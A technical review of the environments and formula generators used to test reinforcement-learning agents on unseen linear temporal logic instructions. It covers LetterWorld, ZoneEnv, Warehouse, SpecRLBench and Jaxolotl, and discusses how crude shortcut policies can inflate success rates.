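# Environments for testing agents on unseen linear temporal logic instructions

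## Instructions in temporal logic and what counts as unseen

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for describing the order in which things happen. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for checking that programs behave as intended. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, later adopted it for giving agents instructions. A formula can express a task such as "reach b, but do not touch a before then" without ambiguity, and a program can check whether the agent carried it out. A program can also generate millions of random formulas, and because the check is automatic, nobody has to label the results. In the standard experiment, researchers train one agent on a stream of random formulas and then test it on formulas it has not seen.

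Agents now do well on unseen temporal logic instructions. How far this shows that they have learnt what "until" and "eventually" mean depends on which formulas were new and how they differed from those in training.

### Propositions and operators

LTL is easiest to illustrate with LetterWorld, a seven-by-seven grid in which each of twelve letters appears on two squares. *LTL2Action* (Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues, 2021) introduced this environment for training agents on LTL.

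A proposition is a basic yes-or-no fact about the current state. LetterWorld has twelve, one per letter, and the proposition a is true when the agent stands on a square marked a. A labelling function takes the current state and returns the set of true propositions. On an a square it returns {a}, and on a blank square it returns the empty set. Formulas refer only to propositions, not to coordinates or moves, so whether an episode satisfies a formula depends only on the sequence of these sets. Vaezipoor and colleagues assume that the labelling function is always correct, as most work in this area does.

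Besides the ordinary "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨), LTL has operators for time:

- F b, "eventually b", is true if the agent stands on b now or at some later step.
- G ¬a, "always not a", is true if the agent never stands on a.
- X b, "next b", is true if the agent stands on b one step from now. F (a ∧ X b) therefore asks for an a with a b immediately after it, which the agent can manage only where the two letters are neighbours.
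- ¬a U b, "not a until b", is true if the agent reaches b at some point and touches no a before that. The b has to come, and once it has come the ban on a lapses.

X and U are enough to define F and G. *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) defines F φ as "true U φ" and G φ as "¬F ¬φ". Nesting operators specifies order, so F (a ∧ F b) requires an a and then a b, while F a ∧ F b accepts them in either order.

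The operators differ in how soon an observer can tell whether the agent has satisfied the instruction. The agent satisfies F b for good by stepping on b. It can violate G ¬a in one step, but it can never guarantee G ¬a in finitely many steps, because it could always step on a later. No finite behaviour can satisfy or violate G F a, "visit a again and again". *Teaching Multiple Tasks to an RL Agent using LTL* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) uses only co-safe formulas, whose truth an agent can guarantee in finitely many steps. Because ¬a U b is co-safe and a permanent ban is not, U is a good way to express avoidance when episodes have to end.

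### A reward that depends on the past

In *LTL2Action*, the agent receives +1 when its behaviour so far guarantees that the formula is true, −1 when it guarantees that the formula is false, and 0 at every other step. Either non-zero reward ends the episode.

The formula ¬a U (b ∧ (¬c U d)) has the form of the avoidance tasks that Vaezipoor and colleagues used. It means roughly that the agent must reach b without touching a, and then reach d without touching c. An agent that steps onto a d earns +1 if it has already reached b and avoided a and c as required, but 0 if it has never been to b. The grid and the move look the same in both cases, so an agent that sees only the grid cannot tell them apart. Standard reinforcement learning methods, however, assume that the reward depends only on the current state and action.

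One remedy is to give the agent a memory and hope that it learns to keep track. The other is progression, which rewrites the formula after every step so that it contains only what remains to be done. In a plain-English example on a poster by Vaezipoor and colleagues, "Get coal or wood, then use the furnace" becomes "Use the furnace" as soon as the agent picks up either material. Fahiem Bacchus and Froduald Kabanza developed progression for planning, and Toro Icarte and colleagues used it to train agents on several LTL tasks at once.

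The rules work on the set σ of propositions that are true at the current step:

- prog(σ, p) = true if p is in σ, and false if it is not
- prog(σ, ¬φ) = ¬prog(σ, φ)
- prog(σ, φ ∧ ψ) = prog(σ, φ) ∧ prog(σ, ψ)
- prog(σ, X φ) = φ
- prog(σ, φ U ψ) = prog(σ, ψ) ∨ (prog(σ, φ) ∧ (φ U ψ))

Under the last and most important rule, an "until" holds if its goal is met starting now, or if its condition holds now and the same "until" holds from the next step on.

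In the first of the example's three events, the agent steps on a blank square. The goal part requires a b and there is none, so it becomes false. The condition ¬a holds, so the original formula remains on the right-hand side. The result is "false or the original formula", which simplifies to the original formula, as it should.

Next the agent steps on b. In the goal part b becomes true and the inner "until" progresses to itself, leaving ¬c U d. On the right-hand side ¬a still holds, so the original formula survives there too. The result is

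(¬c U d) ∨ (¬a U (b ∧ (¬c U d))).

Most people would expect only the first half. The second half is no slip, though, and it does not simplify away. U lets any b serve as the turning point, not just the first one. An agent that touches c after b has therefore not failed, provided that it has never touched a: it can walk back to a b and start the second leg again. The sequence b, c, b, d satisfies the formula. The rough English version given earlier is stricter than the logic. (With plain ordering the problem does not arise. F (a ∧ F b) progresses through a to "F b, or F (a ∧ F b)", and since the second option includes the first, only F b is left.)

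Finally the agent steps on d. The inner "until" becomes true, the whole formula becomes true, and the agent earns +1.

If the agent starts again from the original formula and a is true but b is not, the goal part is false. The condition ¬a is also false, so the whole right-hand side is false and the formula becomes false. The agent gets −1 and the episode ends.

When the agent sees the remaining formula along with the grid, the reward no longer depends on earlier steps. It is +1 when the current step turns the remaining formula into "true" and −1 when it turns it into "false". Vaezipoor and colleagues prove that the best policy (a rule for choosing actions) that uses only the current state and the remaining formula earns as much, on average, as the best policy that uses the entire history of the episode. The proof relies on Bacchus and Kabanza's theorem that a sequence of events satisfies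 a formula exactly when the sequence without its first event satisfies the progressed formula.

### The same formula as an automaton

In the example, progression can produce only three unfinished formulas, plus "true" and "false". These formulas, and the events that lead from one to the next, form an automaton, a finite-state machine that tracks how much of the task is done.

| State | What remains | nothing | a | b | c | d |
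|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | ¬a U (b ∧ (¬c U d)) | Start | failed | After b | Start | Start |
| After b | (¬c U d) ∨ (¬a U (b ∧ (¬c U d))) | After b | Last leg | After b | Start | done |
| Last leg | ¬c U d | Last leg | Last leg | Last leg | failed | done |

The second chance is in the middle row, where c sends the machine back to Start. An a in that row does not cause failure, but it removes the second chance, and a c from Last leg does cause failure.

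Most recent methods build a machine of this kind, a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton (LDBA), directly from the formula. A Büchi automaton reads an endless sequence of events and accepts it if the run passes through an accepting state infinitely often. For a task with an end, the accepting state is "done", which loops to itself. "Limit-deterministic" means that the machine can make certain free jumps only before it enters the part that contains its accepting states. Formulas such as F G a, "reach a and stay there", need such a jump, but the example does not.

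Jackermeier and Abate turn the automaton into a list of subgoals. They follow a path from the current state to an accepting state. For each step of the path, the events that move the machine along it are the ones to reach, and the events that would move the machine anywhere else are the ones to avoid. Events that leave the machine where it is do not matter. The path from Start through After b to "done" gives

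(reach b, avoid a), then (reach d, avoid a and c).

This is a reach-avoid sequence. The second pair lists a among the things to avoid because a would take the machine off the chosen path, although touching a at that point would not fail the task. A person would probably write "reach b, avoid a; then reach d, avoid c", and any run that follows those instructions satisfies the formula. In a third valid path through the table, the agent reaches b, deliberately steps on a and then goes to d, but the detour through a serves no purpose.

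For infinite-horizon tasks, the path ends in a cycle instead of a single looping state, so the sequence repeats forever. These tasks have no final success to reward, so Jackermeier and Abate give the agent a reward of 1 each time it visits an accepting state.

### Five ways for a task to be new

Papers on these agents report success on "unseen" instructions, and the word covers at least five situations.

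1. New letters in a known template. A template is a formula with its propositions replaced by blanks. If training included ¬e U (f ∧ (¬g U h)), then ¬a U (b ∧ (¬c U d)) is new only in its letters. With twelve letters and no repeats, this one template yields 12 × 11 × 10 × 9 = 11,880 formulas, so a random draw can easily be one that the agent never met.

2. A larger formula from the same grammar. The avoidance tasks in *LTL2Action* come from a rule that can be applied to its own output: wherever ¬c U d stands, ¬c U (d ∧ (another such formula)) may stand instead. Training stopped at three levels of nesting, and one of the tests used six.

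3. A new template that no amount of repeating the rule would produce. One example is ¬a U (b ∧ F a), "touch b before a, then go to a". It is shorter than many training formulas and all of its symbols are ordinary LTL. But the avoidance grammar contains no F, and its formulas never use the same letter twice.

4. A new proposition, such as a thirteenth letter, or a colour that was absent in training. *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) adds red, cyan and four other colours to ZoneEnv, a continuous world with coloured regions in place of letters.

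5. A known formula in a changed world. The same paper shrinks and enlarges ZoneEnv's regions and varies how many there are of each colour. A fresh arrangement of the letters in LetterWorld does not count. The agent meets one in every episode of training, since, as *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026) explains, the letters land at random each time, always with a direct path between any two that touches no other letter.

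A formula that puts new letters into a known template is an in-distribution test, because the training generator could have produced it. Larger formulas and new templates are out-of-distribution. Vaezipoor and colleagues distinguish the two cases. Most fresh samples from their generator are new "with high probability", whereas their larger formulas are certain to be new. When a test combines several kinds of novelty, a failure is hard to trace to any one of them.

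### From sketches to formulas

This line of work began with instructions simpler than LTL. Andreas, Klein and Levine (2016), in *Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches*, labelled each task with a list of named steps, such as "get wood" and then "use the workbench", and trained a separate small policy for each name. The agent had to learn from reward what each name meant. Given the list for a held-out task, it could run the corresponding policies in sequence without further training. Toro Icarte and colleagues objected that a list imposes an order even where none is needed. They translated ten of the crafting tasks into LTL, and removing the unnecessary orderings raised the best achievable reward by 8 per cent. Their method learnt a separate value function for every formula that progression could produce, but they tested it on the same ten tasks used for training, so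 the experiment did not test unseen instructions.

Two papers from 2020 changed this. *Encoding formulas as deep networks* (Kuo, Katz and Barbu, 2020) built a neural network for each formula from reusable parts, one per operator or proposition, connected in the same way as the formula's parse tree. In a purely symbolic task, the agent satisfied 97 per cent of its 10,000 training formulas and 90 per cent of new formulas of similar length. The figure fell to 60 per cent for formulas of 10 to 15 symbols and 39 per cent for those of 15 to 20. *Systematic Generalisation of Temporal Tasks through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (León, Shanahan and Belardinelli, 2020) used a hand-written module to process the temporal part and give the network one small task at a time. In *LTL2Action* (2021), the agent reads the whole remaining formula, and progression updates it. That paper also introduced LetterWorld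 and ZoneEnv, which are still in use. *Jaxolotl* (Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate, 2026) includes both in a benchmark suite that compares six methods.

### Learning the meaning or interpolating

León and colleagues took the term "systematic generalisation" from the study of human language. For example, someone who understands "get wood" and knows what iron is will also understand "get iron". An agent might instead succeed by interpolation, when the new formula resembles training formulas closely enough that roughly the same behaviour works.

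A high score does not by itself show that an agent is following its instructions. Kuo and colleagues found that random formulas often had so much in common that one fixed sequence of moves satisfied most of them, so they wrote a filter to remove the easy and repetitive ones. Even with the filter, an agent in their crafting world that never saw the formula satisfied 48 per cent of the new formulas, against 67 per cent for the full network. Most of the full network's successes may therefore have depended little on reading the instruction.

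León and colleagues met the same problem and designed a test for it. They placed the trained agent in maps with one rewarding and one penalised object and gave it either reliable instructions, which pointed to the rewarding object, or deceptive ones, which pointed to the other. An agent that follows instructions should do well with the first kind and badly with the second. After training on six objects in the crafting world, a standard network from work on Atari games scored 3.89 with reliable instructions and 3.92 with deceptive ones, on a scale where a random walker scores 1, so the instructions made almost no difference to its score. A network whose first layers matched the tiles of the grid scored 3.25 and 0.26, though with a wide spread over five runs. In the ordinary test on new objects, however, the Atari network had earned the higher reward, 2.87 against 1.8, so ranking by reward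 alone would have picked the network that did not follow instructions.

The test is limited evidence about LTL. "Not" in these instructions means "fetch something other than this", which requires a different skill from avoiding a letter until some event has happened. And the hand-written module handled all the ordering.

For LTL proper, the difficulty can be seen in the goal that Jackermeier and colleagues set for the whole field, which is a single policy that maximises the chance of satisfying a formula drawn from some distribution. The distribution can be anything, and the success rate is an average over it. An agent in LetterWorld could follow a crude rule of avoiding every letter that has a ¬ in front of it for the whole episode and visiting the remaining letters in the order they are written. Given enough time, this agent would satisfy practically any formula from the avoidance grammar,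 at any depth, because no letter occurs twice, so a forbidden letter is never needed later, and a route that avoids it always exists. The agent would pass tests with new letters and tests with larger formulas even though its rule doesn't account for bans ending.

Given ¬a U (b ∧ F a), the same agent would fail, because it would reach b and then avoid a. The formulas in the training grammar require only the crude rule, so it is unfair to expect the agent to have learned more. For the same reason, we can conclude little from a success rate without knowing which formulas the generator can produce.

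## The environments: LetterWorld, ZoneEnv and their successors

The crude rule of avoiding every negated letter works partly because of the formulas and partly because the grid always has a route around the forbidden letters. The meaning of a success rate therefore depends on both the world and the formula generator. Most experiments on unseen LTL formulas use LetterWorld, ZoneEnv or a world derived from them.

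### LetterWorld

The grid has 49 squares, of which 24 carry a letter and 25 are blank. The grid wraps around, so an agent that walks off the right edge reappears on the left, and no two squares are more than six moves apart. The agent starts every episode in the same corner. At each step it must move one square up, down, left or right.

The agent sees the whole grid as a stack of thirteen 7×7 layers of zeros and ones, one layer for each letter and one for the agent itself. The view is always centred on the agent, but it still shows every cell because the grid wraps around.

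An episode ends when the agent has satisfied or violated the formula, or after 75 steps. That is enough for twelve trips of the maximum length, although detours use some of those steps. Vaezipoor and colleagues discount rewards by a factor of 0.94 per step, so a success on the last step is worth about 1 per cent of an immediate one. For infinite-horizon formulas, researchers let the episode run for a fixed time and count visits to accepting states.

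The letters can be arranged in more than 10³³ ways, so memorising maps does not help. In Jackermeier and colleagues' specification, LetterWorld uses only those arrangements in which the agent can reach every square without crossing another letter, so the blank squares form one connected region that every letter borders.

### ZoneEnv

ZoneEnv has the same kind of task in continuous space. Vaezipoor and colleagues built it from Safety Gym, OpenAI's collection of simulated worlds for research on safe exploration. A point robot moves on a walled plane with eight circular zones, two in each of four colours. Each colour has a proposition that is true while the robot is inside a zone of that colour. The agent controls the robot's steering and forward or backward acceleration, and the original version has a limit of 1,000 steps.

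In Jackermeier and colleagues' Jaxolotl version, the arena measures 6.6 by 6.6 metres and each zone has a radius of 0.4 metres. At the start of each episode, the program places the zones and the robot at random within the central 5 by 5 metres, keeping zone centres at least 1.1 metres apart.

The robot senses the zones through a simulated lidar, a sensor that measures distance in many directions. For each of the four colours, the lidar gives one reading in each of 16 directions, and the reading is higher when the nearest zone of that colour is closer. Because the colours are read separately, a blue zone never hides a yellow one. Besides these 64 readings, the robot receives five numbers describing its acceleration, velocity and rate of turning. None of the 69 numbers shows where the edge of the arena is, although in this version the episode ends if the robot leaves.

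### Avoidance that never blocks the way

Without LetterWorld's rule for rejecting layouts, the two a's and two c's could fill the four squares next to the agent's starting corner, and the agent could not leave to satisfy ¬(a ∨ c) U b. But the rule also makes avoidance much easier than it is in general.

An agent that receives its targets in the right order, as Jackermeier and Abate's agent does from the automaton, could satisfy almost any finite-horizon formula in LetterWorld by walking to each target along blank squares, without checking which letters are forbidden. The exceptions are formulas with X and formulas that require some letter to be true at every step. The agent would even satisfy ¬a U (b ∧ F a), the formula that defeats the crude rule, because it would go to b and then to a. Treating every letter except its current target as forbidden would at most make it slower.

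Success and violation rates therefore cannot distinguish this agent from one that knows exactly which letters are forbidden and until when. The number of steps might, since an agent that understands the formula can take shortcuts across permitted letters. LetterWorld does reveal when an agent ignores bans altogether, because the shortest path to b often crosses other letters. But too much caution never makes the task impossible. The agent never has to cross a permitted letter because forbidden ones block every other route to b, or give up on one copy of b because forbidden letters surround it.

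ZoneEnv has no such rule, but its spacing has a similar effect. Zone centres are at least 1.1 metres apart and each zone has a radius of 0.4 metres, so the gap between two zones is at least 0.3 metres, which is wide enough for the point robot. However, the robot builds up speed and can slide into a zone it should avoid. Avoidance in ZoneEnv therefore tests steering more than route choice.

Both worlds also let an agent undo any move that doesn't break a ban. The layout stays the same for the whole episode, so an agent that heads for the wrong copy of a letter loses only time. In ConveyorWorld and ZoneEnv-NM, two variants made to test foresight, some moves can't be undone even though they break no ban.

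### One proposition at a time

Each square in LetterWorld holds at most one letter, and zones in the standard ZoneEnv don't overlap, so at most one proposition is true at any step. LetterWorld's twelve propositions have 4,096 possible combinations of truth values, but only 13 can occur, one for each letter alone and one for no letter.

This leaves part of the logic untested. The agent can never satisfy F (a ∧ b), since it can't be in two places at once, and "reach b while a is false" is the same task as "reach b". Some details of the operators also never come up. F (a ∧ F b) is true if a and b hold on the same step, because "eventually" includes the present, and ¬a U b is true if a and b become true together, because a is banned only on the steps before b. An agent could misinterpret all of these cases, treating propositions simply as names for places that exclude one another, without lowering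 its score.

LetterWorld also cannot test whether an agent can keep a proposition true. The agent has to move at every step, so it leaves each letter immediately unless the letter's two copies are adjacent and it can move between them. In ZoneEnv, a robot can "reach a and stay there" by braking inside the zone. Jaxolotl includes tasks of this type only for ZoneEnv and Warehouse.

Vaezipoor and colleagues used LTLBootcamp, a stripped-down environment with a single state and no map, for pretraining. Each action makes one proposition true, so the agent again never encounters more than one at a time. The agent has to reduce the formula to "true" in as few steps as possible. It can practise the order of events this way without learning to move.

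### Warehouse

Warehouse allows several propositions to be true at once. It was introduced in the same work as StructLTL, one of the methods in Jaxolotl. The world is the same size as ZoneEnv's, and the robot moves in the same way but can also carry objects. Four vases and four crates lie at random positions. Three rectangular regions stay in the same place in every episode: region A (2.2 by 2.2 metres), region B (2.9 by 1.5 metres) and a door area (1.6 by 0.8 metres).

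At each step the robot steers and chooses one of five interactions: pick up a vase, drop a vase, pick up a crate, drop a crate, or do nothing. It must be within 0.2 metres of an object to pick it up. A dropped object stays where the robot dropped it, and the robot must wait ten steps before picking it up again. The robot observes 47 numbers, which cover its own motion and position, the direction of each region, lidar readings for vases and crates, and whether it is carrying either. The episode ends early if the robot leaves the world.

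The five propositions are the three regions, "carrying a vase" and "carrying a crate". The regions don't overlap, so the robot has four possible locations (one of the regions or none). It can carry a vase, a crate, both or neither, so 4 × 4 = 16 of the 32 conceivable combinations are possible.

Conjunction is useful with these propositions. F (vase ∧ A) requires the robot to bring a vase into region A, and visiting a vase and then the region is not enough. G ¬(crate ∧ B) forbids the robot to carry a crate in region B, but it may still enter B empty-handed and carry crates elsewhere. An agent that avoided everything after a ¬ would restrict itself needlessly here and would fail some tasks. The robot can also keep carrying an object as it moves, so vase U A, "keep hold of a vase until you are in region A", is feasible once the robot has a vase, whereas its LetterWorld counterpart, a U b, is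 almost always infeasible.

### SpecRLBench and the robot arm

*SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, April 2026) widened the range of environments in other ways, with 19 variants based on LetterWorld, ZoneEnv and a robot arm. It keeps the limits of 75 steps for LetterWorld and 1,000 for ZoneEnv.

The main change to LetterWorld is that users can restrict the agent's view to nearby squares, so it has to search for letters. In the original, it always knows where they are. ZoneEnv gains two robots: Car, which drives two wheels independently, and Ant, which has four legs and controls the torque at each joint. Users can also replace the lidar with a forward-facing camera, choose the number of zones and make the zones move. Moving zones sometimes overlap temporarily, so two colours can be true at once. They can also close the gaps between them, so a clear route is no longer guaranteed.

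Another variant puts several agents in one world and gives them a joint formula. Each proposition has an agent's number as a subscript, so F (blue₀ ∧ blue₁) requires agents 0 and 1 to be in blue zones at the same time at some point. Conjunction matters here too, even though each agent can be in only one zone at a time.

Guo and colleagues found that success fell and violations rose with robot bodies that were harder to control, camera images, restricted views and moving zones. They used in-distribution formulas, so the drop reflects difficulty with control and perception. If the Ant robot enters a forbidden zone, it may have stumbled rather than misunderstood the instruction. The harder environments are closer to real robotics, but they are not necessarily better tests of whether an agent understands operators such as "until".

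The arm environment places coloured regions in the space around a robot arm with seven joints. In its simpler mode, the propositions concern only the gripper. In the other, formulas can set separate requirements for the gripper and the rest of the arm, such as moving the gripper to blue while keeping the rest of the arm out of green. Guo and colleagues left grasping out of both modes because they wanted to test temporal logic rather than manual skill.

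FrankaZoneEnv is Jaxolotl's version of this environment, with a simulated Franka Panda arm. The regions are virtual spheres with a radius of 7 centimetres, one for each colour. By default there are eight, placed at random in a box of 52 by 64 by 48 centimetres with their centres at least 14 centimetres apart. A colour is true while the point between the gripper's fingers is inside its sphere. The spheres don't overlap, so again only one colour can be true at a time. The rest of the arm can pass through a sphere the agent has been told to avoid without violating the instruction.

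At each step in FrankaZoneEnv, the agent moves the gripper by up to 2 centimetres and rotates it by up to 0.1 radians, and a conventional controller works out the joint movements. The agent observes 72 numbers, which describe the state of the arm and the position and distance of every sphere. The program also varies the arm's starting posture slightly. Users can set the number of colours, which makes the environment suitable for studying the effect of a larger vocabulary.

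### Labels that are never wrong

The labelling function is always correct in these environments because the simulator stores the exact positions of the robot and the zones. The program that tracks the task uses these labels rather than the agent's observations. In the camera version of ZoneEnv, the agent has to find a blue zone from pixels, but the labelling function detects when it has arrived.

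On a real robot, detectors make mistakes. Under ¬a U b, a detector that wrongly reports a turns the formula into "false" although the robot has done nothing wrong. A detector that misses b leaves the robot searching for b when it is already there. A sensible agent might stay longer to make sure, or keep further away from a when its sensors are poor, but these environments give it no reason to learn either habit. Jackermeier and colleagues list learned and uncertain labelling functions among the open problems, and point to one method, by Pannacci and others (2026), that learns to recognise propositions while it learns to act.

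### Jaxolotl as software

Until recently, each method came with its own code, version of the environments and test formulas. A difference in scores could come from any of these. Guo and colleagues gave all methods in SpecRLBench the same environments and policy network sizes, but ran each method's official code, so differences in training procedure remained.

Jaxolotl, released in September 2026, puts six methods and four main environments (LetterWorld, ZoneEnv, Warehouse and FrankaZoneEnv) into one code base. Four methods come from papers already mentioned: LTL2Action, DeepLTL, GenZ-LTL from *One Subgoal at a Time*, and SemLTL from *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions*. The other two are GCRL-LTL, which trains a policy to reach single propositions and plans over them, and StructLTL. The code has separate parts for processing the observation,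 processing the task and choosing actions, so researchers can change how an agent represents its task without changing the rest.

The comparison is still not perfectly even, because some methods do not fit every environment. For example, GCRL-LTL needs a version of ZoneEnv with a fixed set of actions, and it cannot run in Warehouse.

The code is fast because it runs entirely in JAX, a Python library that compiles numerical programs for graphics processors. Compiled programs need arrays of fixed size, but LTL formulas and automata vary in size, so Jaxolotl does the symbolic work before training. It draws a fixed number of tasks, converts each into arrays and pads them to a common size. For a method based on automata, the result resembles the three-row table for ¬a U (b ∧ (¬c U d)), with a row for each state and a column for each event. During training, the code keeps track of the task by looking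 up a cell.

Jackermeier and colleagues timed two of the methods on ZoneEnv, using consumer hardware. Ten training runs of GenZ-LTL took 3.7 minutes instead of 13.4 hours, the 220-fold speed-up they advertise. Ten runs of DeepLTL took 8.2 minutes instead of 14.0 hours, which is 102 times faster. Single runs were 47 and 34 times faster, respectively; the gain is smaller because much of it comes from training several agents in parallel. They also replaced ZoneEnv's physics engine with a lighter model of the robot to simplify the computation. Final success rates on ZoneEnv stayed within 1.1 per cent of those from the original code for all six methods.

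Speed matters because two training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce agents of very different quality. Testing one agent for more episodes measures that agent more precisely, but it doesn't show how an agent from another run would perform. Adding test formulas doesn't solve the problem either, because an agent that steers badly will do badly on all of them. Ten agents tested on twenty formulas therefore provide ten independent observations, not two hundred, and Jaxolotl computes its confidence intervals accordingly.

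SpecRLBench reports results from five seeds with 100 episodes each, and Jaxolotl from ten seeds with 512 episodes per formula. If the agents vary equally in both cases, going from five seeds to ten makes a 95 per cent confidence interval about 42 per cent narrower. Even ten seeds can be too few. On FrankaZoneEnv, GCRL-LTL's average success rate was 55 per cent, plus or minus 27 percentage points. The intervals reflect only chance variation in training and in testing on a fixed list of formulas, so running more seeds cannot show how well agents would do on formulas outside that list.

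The table below compares the environments. Its last column gives the number of combinations of true and false propositions that can occur, including the one in which all are false.

| Environment | What the agent sees | How it acts | New in each episode | Combinations that can occur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld (75 steps) | Whole grid, centred on itself | Four directions | Positions of the letters | 13 of 4,096 |
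| ZoneEnv (1,000 steps) | Lidar for each colour, own motion | Steering and acceleration | Positions of zones and robot | 5 of 16 |
| Warehouse | Lidar for objects, directions to regions, own position and load | Steering and acceleration, plus picking up and dropping | Positions of vases and crates | 16 of 32 |
| FrankaZoneEnv (eight colours) | Position and distance of each sphere, state of the arm | Small shifts and rotations of the gripper | Positions of spheres, posture of the arm | 9 of 256 |
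| SpecRLBench: LetterWorld with partial view (75 steps) | Nearby squares only | Four directions | Positions of the letters | 13 of 4,096 |
| SpecRLBench: ZoneEnv variants (1,000 steps) | Lidar or camera | Point, Car or Ant robot | Positions of the zones, which may also move | 5 of 16, more if moving zones overlap |
| SpecRLBench: two agents in ZoneEnv, fixed zones | Lidar for zones and for the other agent | Each agent controls its own robot | Positions of the zones | 25 of 256 |
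| SpecRLBench: arm | Direction and distance of each region | Movements of the arm | Positions of the regions | Depends on whether formulas name the gripper alone or the arm too |

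## What the formula generators can and cannot produce

A generator's rules determine which formulas an agent can see in training and how often. Anyone who reads the rules can work out, before any training, the least an agent must know to satisfy every formula the generator produces. This section starts with the two generators that Vaezipoor and colleagues wrote for LetterWorld, because later papers still train and test on the same two kinds of formula.

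### The two grammars

Each generator is a grammar, a set of replacement rules that a program applies until only letters and operators remain. The first produces what Vaezipoor and colleagues call Partially-Ordered Tasks:

- formula → sequence ∧ formula, or just sequence
- sequence → F (term ∧ sequence), or F term
- term → a letter, or letter ∨ letter

The generator joins one to four sequences (the conjuncts), each one to five steps long, and each step has a 0.25 chance of being a choice between two letters. For example, it can produce F ((a ∨ b) ∧ F c) ∧ F (c ∧ F d), which requires a or b and then c, and also c and then d. The two sequences can share a visit to c, so an agent that visits a, c and d in that order satisfies the formula.

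This grammar contains no negation, so the agent can fail only by running out of time. With enough time, it could satisfy the formula without reading it. Each tour of all twelve letters includes the next letter of every sequence, so five tours satisfy any formula whose sequences have at most five steps, however many sequences there are. Reading the formula helps only because episodes stop after 75 steps and later rewards are discounted. Vaezipoor and colleagues note that finding the quickest solution is computationally intractable for most of these tasks. The tasks are therefore a good test of efficient ordering, but they don't test avoidance.

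Avoidance comes from the second grammar:

- formula → sequence ∧ formula, or just sequence
- sequence → ¬letter U (letter ∧ sequence), or ¬letter U letter

Here the program generates formulas made of one sequence, or two joined by ∧, with one to three nested steps in each sequence. A typical formula is (¬a U (k ∧ (¬h U j))) ∧ (¬g U (l ∧ (¬f U i))). Every step has exactly one letter to reach and one to avoid. The grammar has no F, G, X or ∨, so it cannot produce a step with nothing to avoid, a permanent ban on a letter, a choice of goals or a conditional instruction such as "if you touch a, go to b afterwards".

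An avoidance formula also may not contain the same letter twice, a rule that matters more than the grammar itself. Vaezipoor and colleagues added it so that every formula has a solution, but their example of a formula without one, ¬a U a, is mistaken. Under their own definition of U, a is forbidden only in the steps before the agent reaches it, so stepping on a satisfies the formula, which is equivalent to F a.

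In LetterWorld, no agent can satisfy (¬a U b) ∧ (¬b U a), because whichever letter it touches first breaks one of the bans. It also can't satisfy ¬a U (b ∧ (¬b U c)), because the inner "until" starts while the agent is standing on b, which ¬b forbids. The rule against repetition removes these formulas, but it also removes satisfiable ones such as ¬a U (b ∧ (¬c U a)), "reach b without touching a, then reach a without touching c".

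### Half a billion formulas in nine templates

Vaezipoor and colleagues report over 970 million possible avoidance tasks. A recount from their published ranges gives 510,287,712, or 1,019,898,132 if swapping the two conjuncts makes a new formula. Neither total matches theirs closely, though the second does exceed 970 million. The discrepancy doesn't affect the number of templates, which the paper doesn't report. There are nine templates, because one conjunct can have three depths and two conjuncts can have six combinations of depths.

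The table shows the arithmetic for each template, ignoring the order of the conjuncts. The last column assumes that every number of conjuncts and every depth is equally likely. The paper says that the program samples sizes randomly within the ranges, but it doesn't give the probabilities.

| Depths of the conjuncts | Formulas | Share of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 11,880 | 1/6 |
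| 3 | 665,280 | 1/6 |
| 1 and 1 | 5,940 | 1/18 |
| 1 and 2 | 665,280 | 1/9 |
| 1 and 3 | 19,958,400 | 1/9 |
| 2 and 2 | 9,979,200 | 1/18 |
| 2 and 3 | 239,500,800 | 1/9 |
| 3 and 3 | 239,500,800 | 1/18 |

On that assumption, a sixth of all episodes use one of just 132 formulas. The two largest templates, which contain 94 per cent of the formulas, also account for a sixth of the episodes.

This affects how many test formulas are new. If training lasts a million episodes, each of the 132 shortest formulas appears about 1,260 times and each formula of depth 2 about 14 times, while most formulas in the bigger templates never appear. If the program then draws a formula for testing, there is about a 44 per cent chance that the agent has already seen that exact formula, which is much higher than a total of half a billion formulas suggests.

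The Partially-Ordered generator is more varied. Vaezipoor and colleagues report that it can produce over 5 × 10³⁹ tasks. These tasks fit 125 templates, one for each combination of depths, if a choice between two letters is treated the same as a single letter, and 720,719 templates if the two are treated as different.

New combinations of letters still test an agent even when there are few templates, because LTL2Action's network isn't built to treat a and b as playing the same kind of role. An agent that handles hundreds of millions of combinations after training on a fraction of them has learnt something about swapping letters. The nine templates describe only the instructions at the start of an episode. Progression produces others during the episode, such as the formula with two alternatives that remains after the agent reaches b in ¬a U (b ∧ (¬c U d)), but all of them are remnants of the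 nine.

The rule against repetition also limits the size of an avoidance formula. Each step uses up two letters, and LetterWorld has twelve, so a formula can have at most six steps. Training includes formulas of that size, with two sequences of three steps. The larger avoidance formulas that Vaezipoor and colleagues reserved for testing are a single sequence of six steps and three sequences of two steps. Both arrange six steps in a new way but have no more steps or letters than the largest training formulas. The larger Partially-Ordered tests have no such limit, because letters may recur in them. One kind has two to four sequences of fifteen steps, and the other has twelve sequences of three to five steps.

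### ZoneEnv: thirty-six formulas

In the original ZoneEnv experiments, the avoidance generator could produce only 36 formulas, 4 × 3 = 12 at depth 1 and 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 at depth 2. Vaezipoor and colleagues used one sequence of depth 1 or 2, explaining that the agent got too little reward from longer tasks. With four colours, the rule against repetition would have ruled out a third step anyway.

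An agent can practise all 36 formulas many times. If the two depths are equally likely, the chance that the agent has not seen every formula after 500 episodes is below one in a thousand. A newly sampled formula is therefore almost certainly one the agent already knows, with the zones arranged differently. A high score shows that the agent can steer and can tell 36 instructions apart. This is a respectable result for continuous control, but a lookup table with 36 entries would be enough for the language part.

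### A shortcut that treats every ban as permanent

LetterWorld has too many formulas for a lookup table, but an agent can handle every avoidance formula with a crude rule, which is to permanently avoid every negated letter and visit the others in the order written.

Take (¬a U (b ∧ (¬c U d))) ∧ (¬e U f). The agent visits b, d and f and never touches a, c or e. The formula can be checked from the inside out:

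1. When the agent steps on d, "¬c U d" is true. It was already true when the agent stood on b, since there was no c in between.
2. So "b ∧ (¬c U d)" was true on the b square, and the agent had touched no a before it. The first conjunct holds.
3. The agent reaches f last and has touched no e at any point. The second conjunct holds as well.

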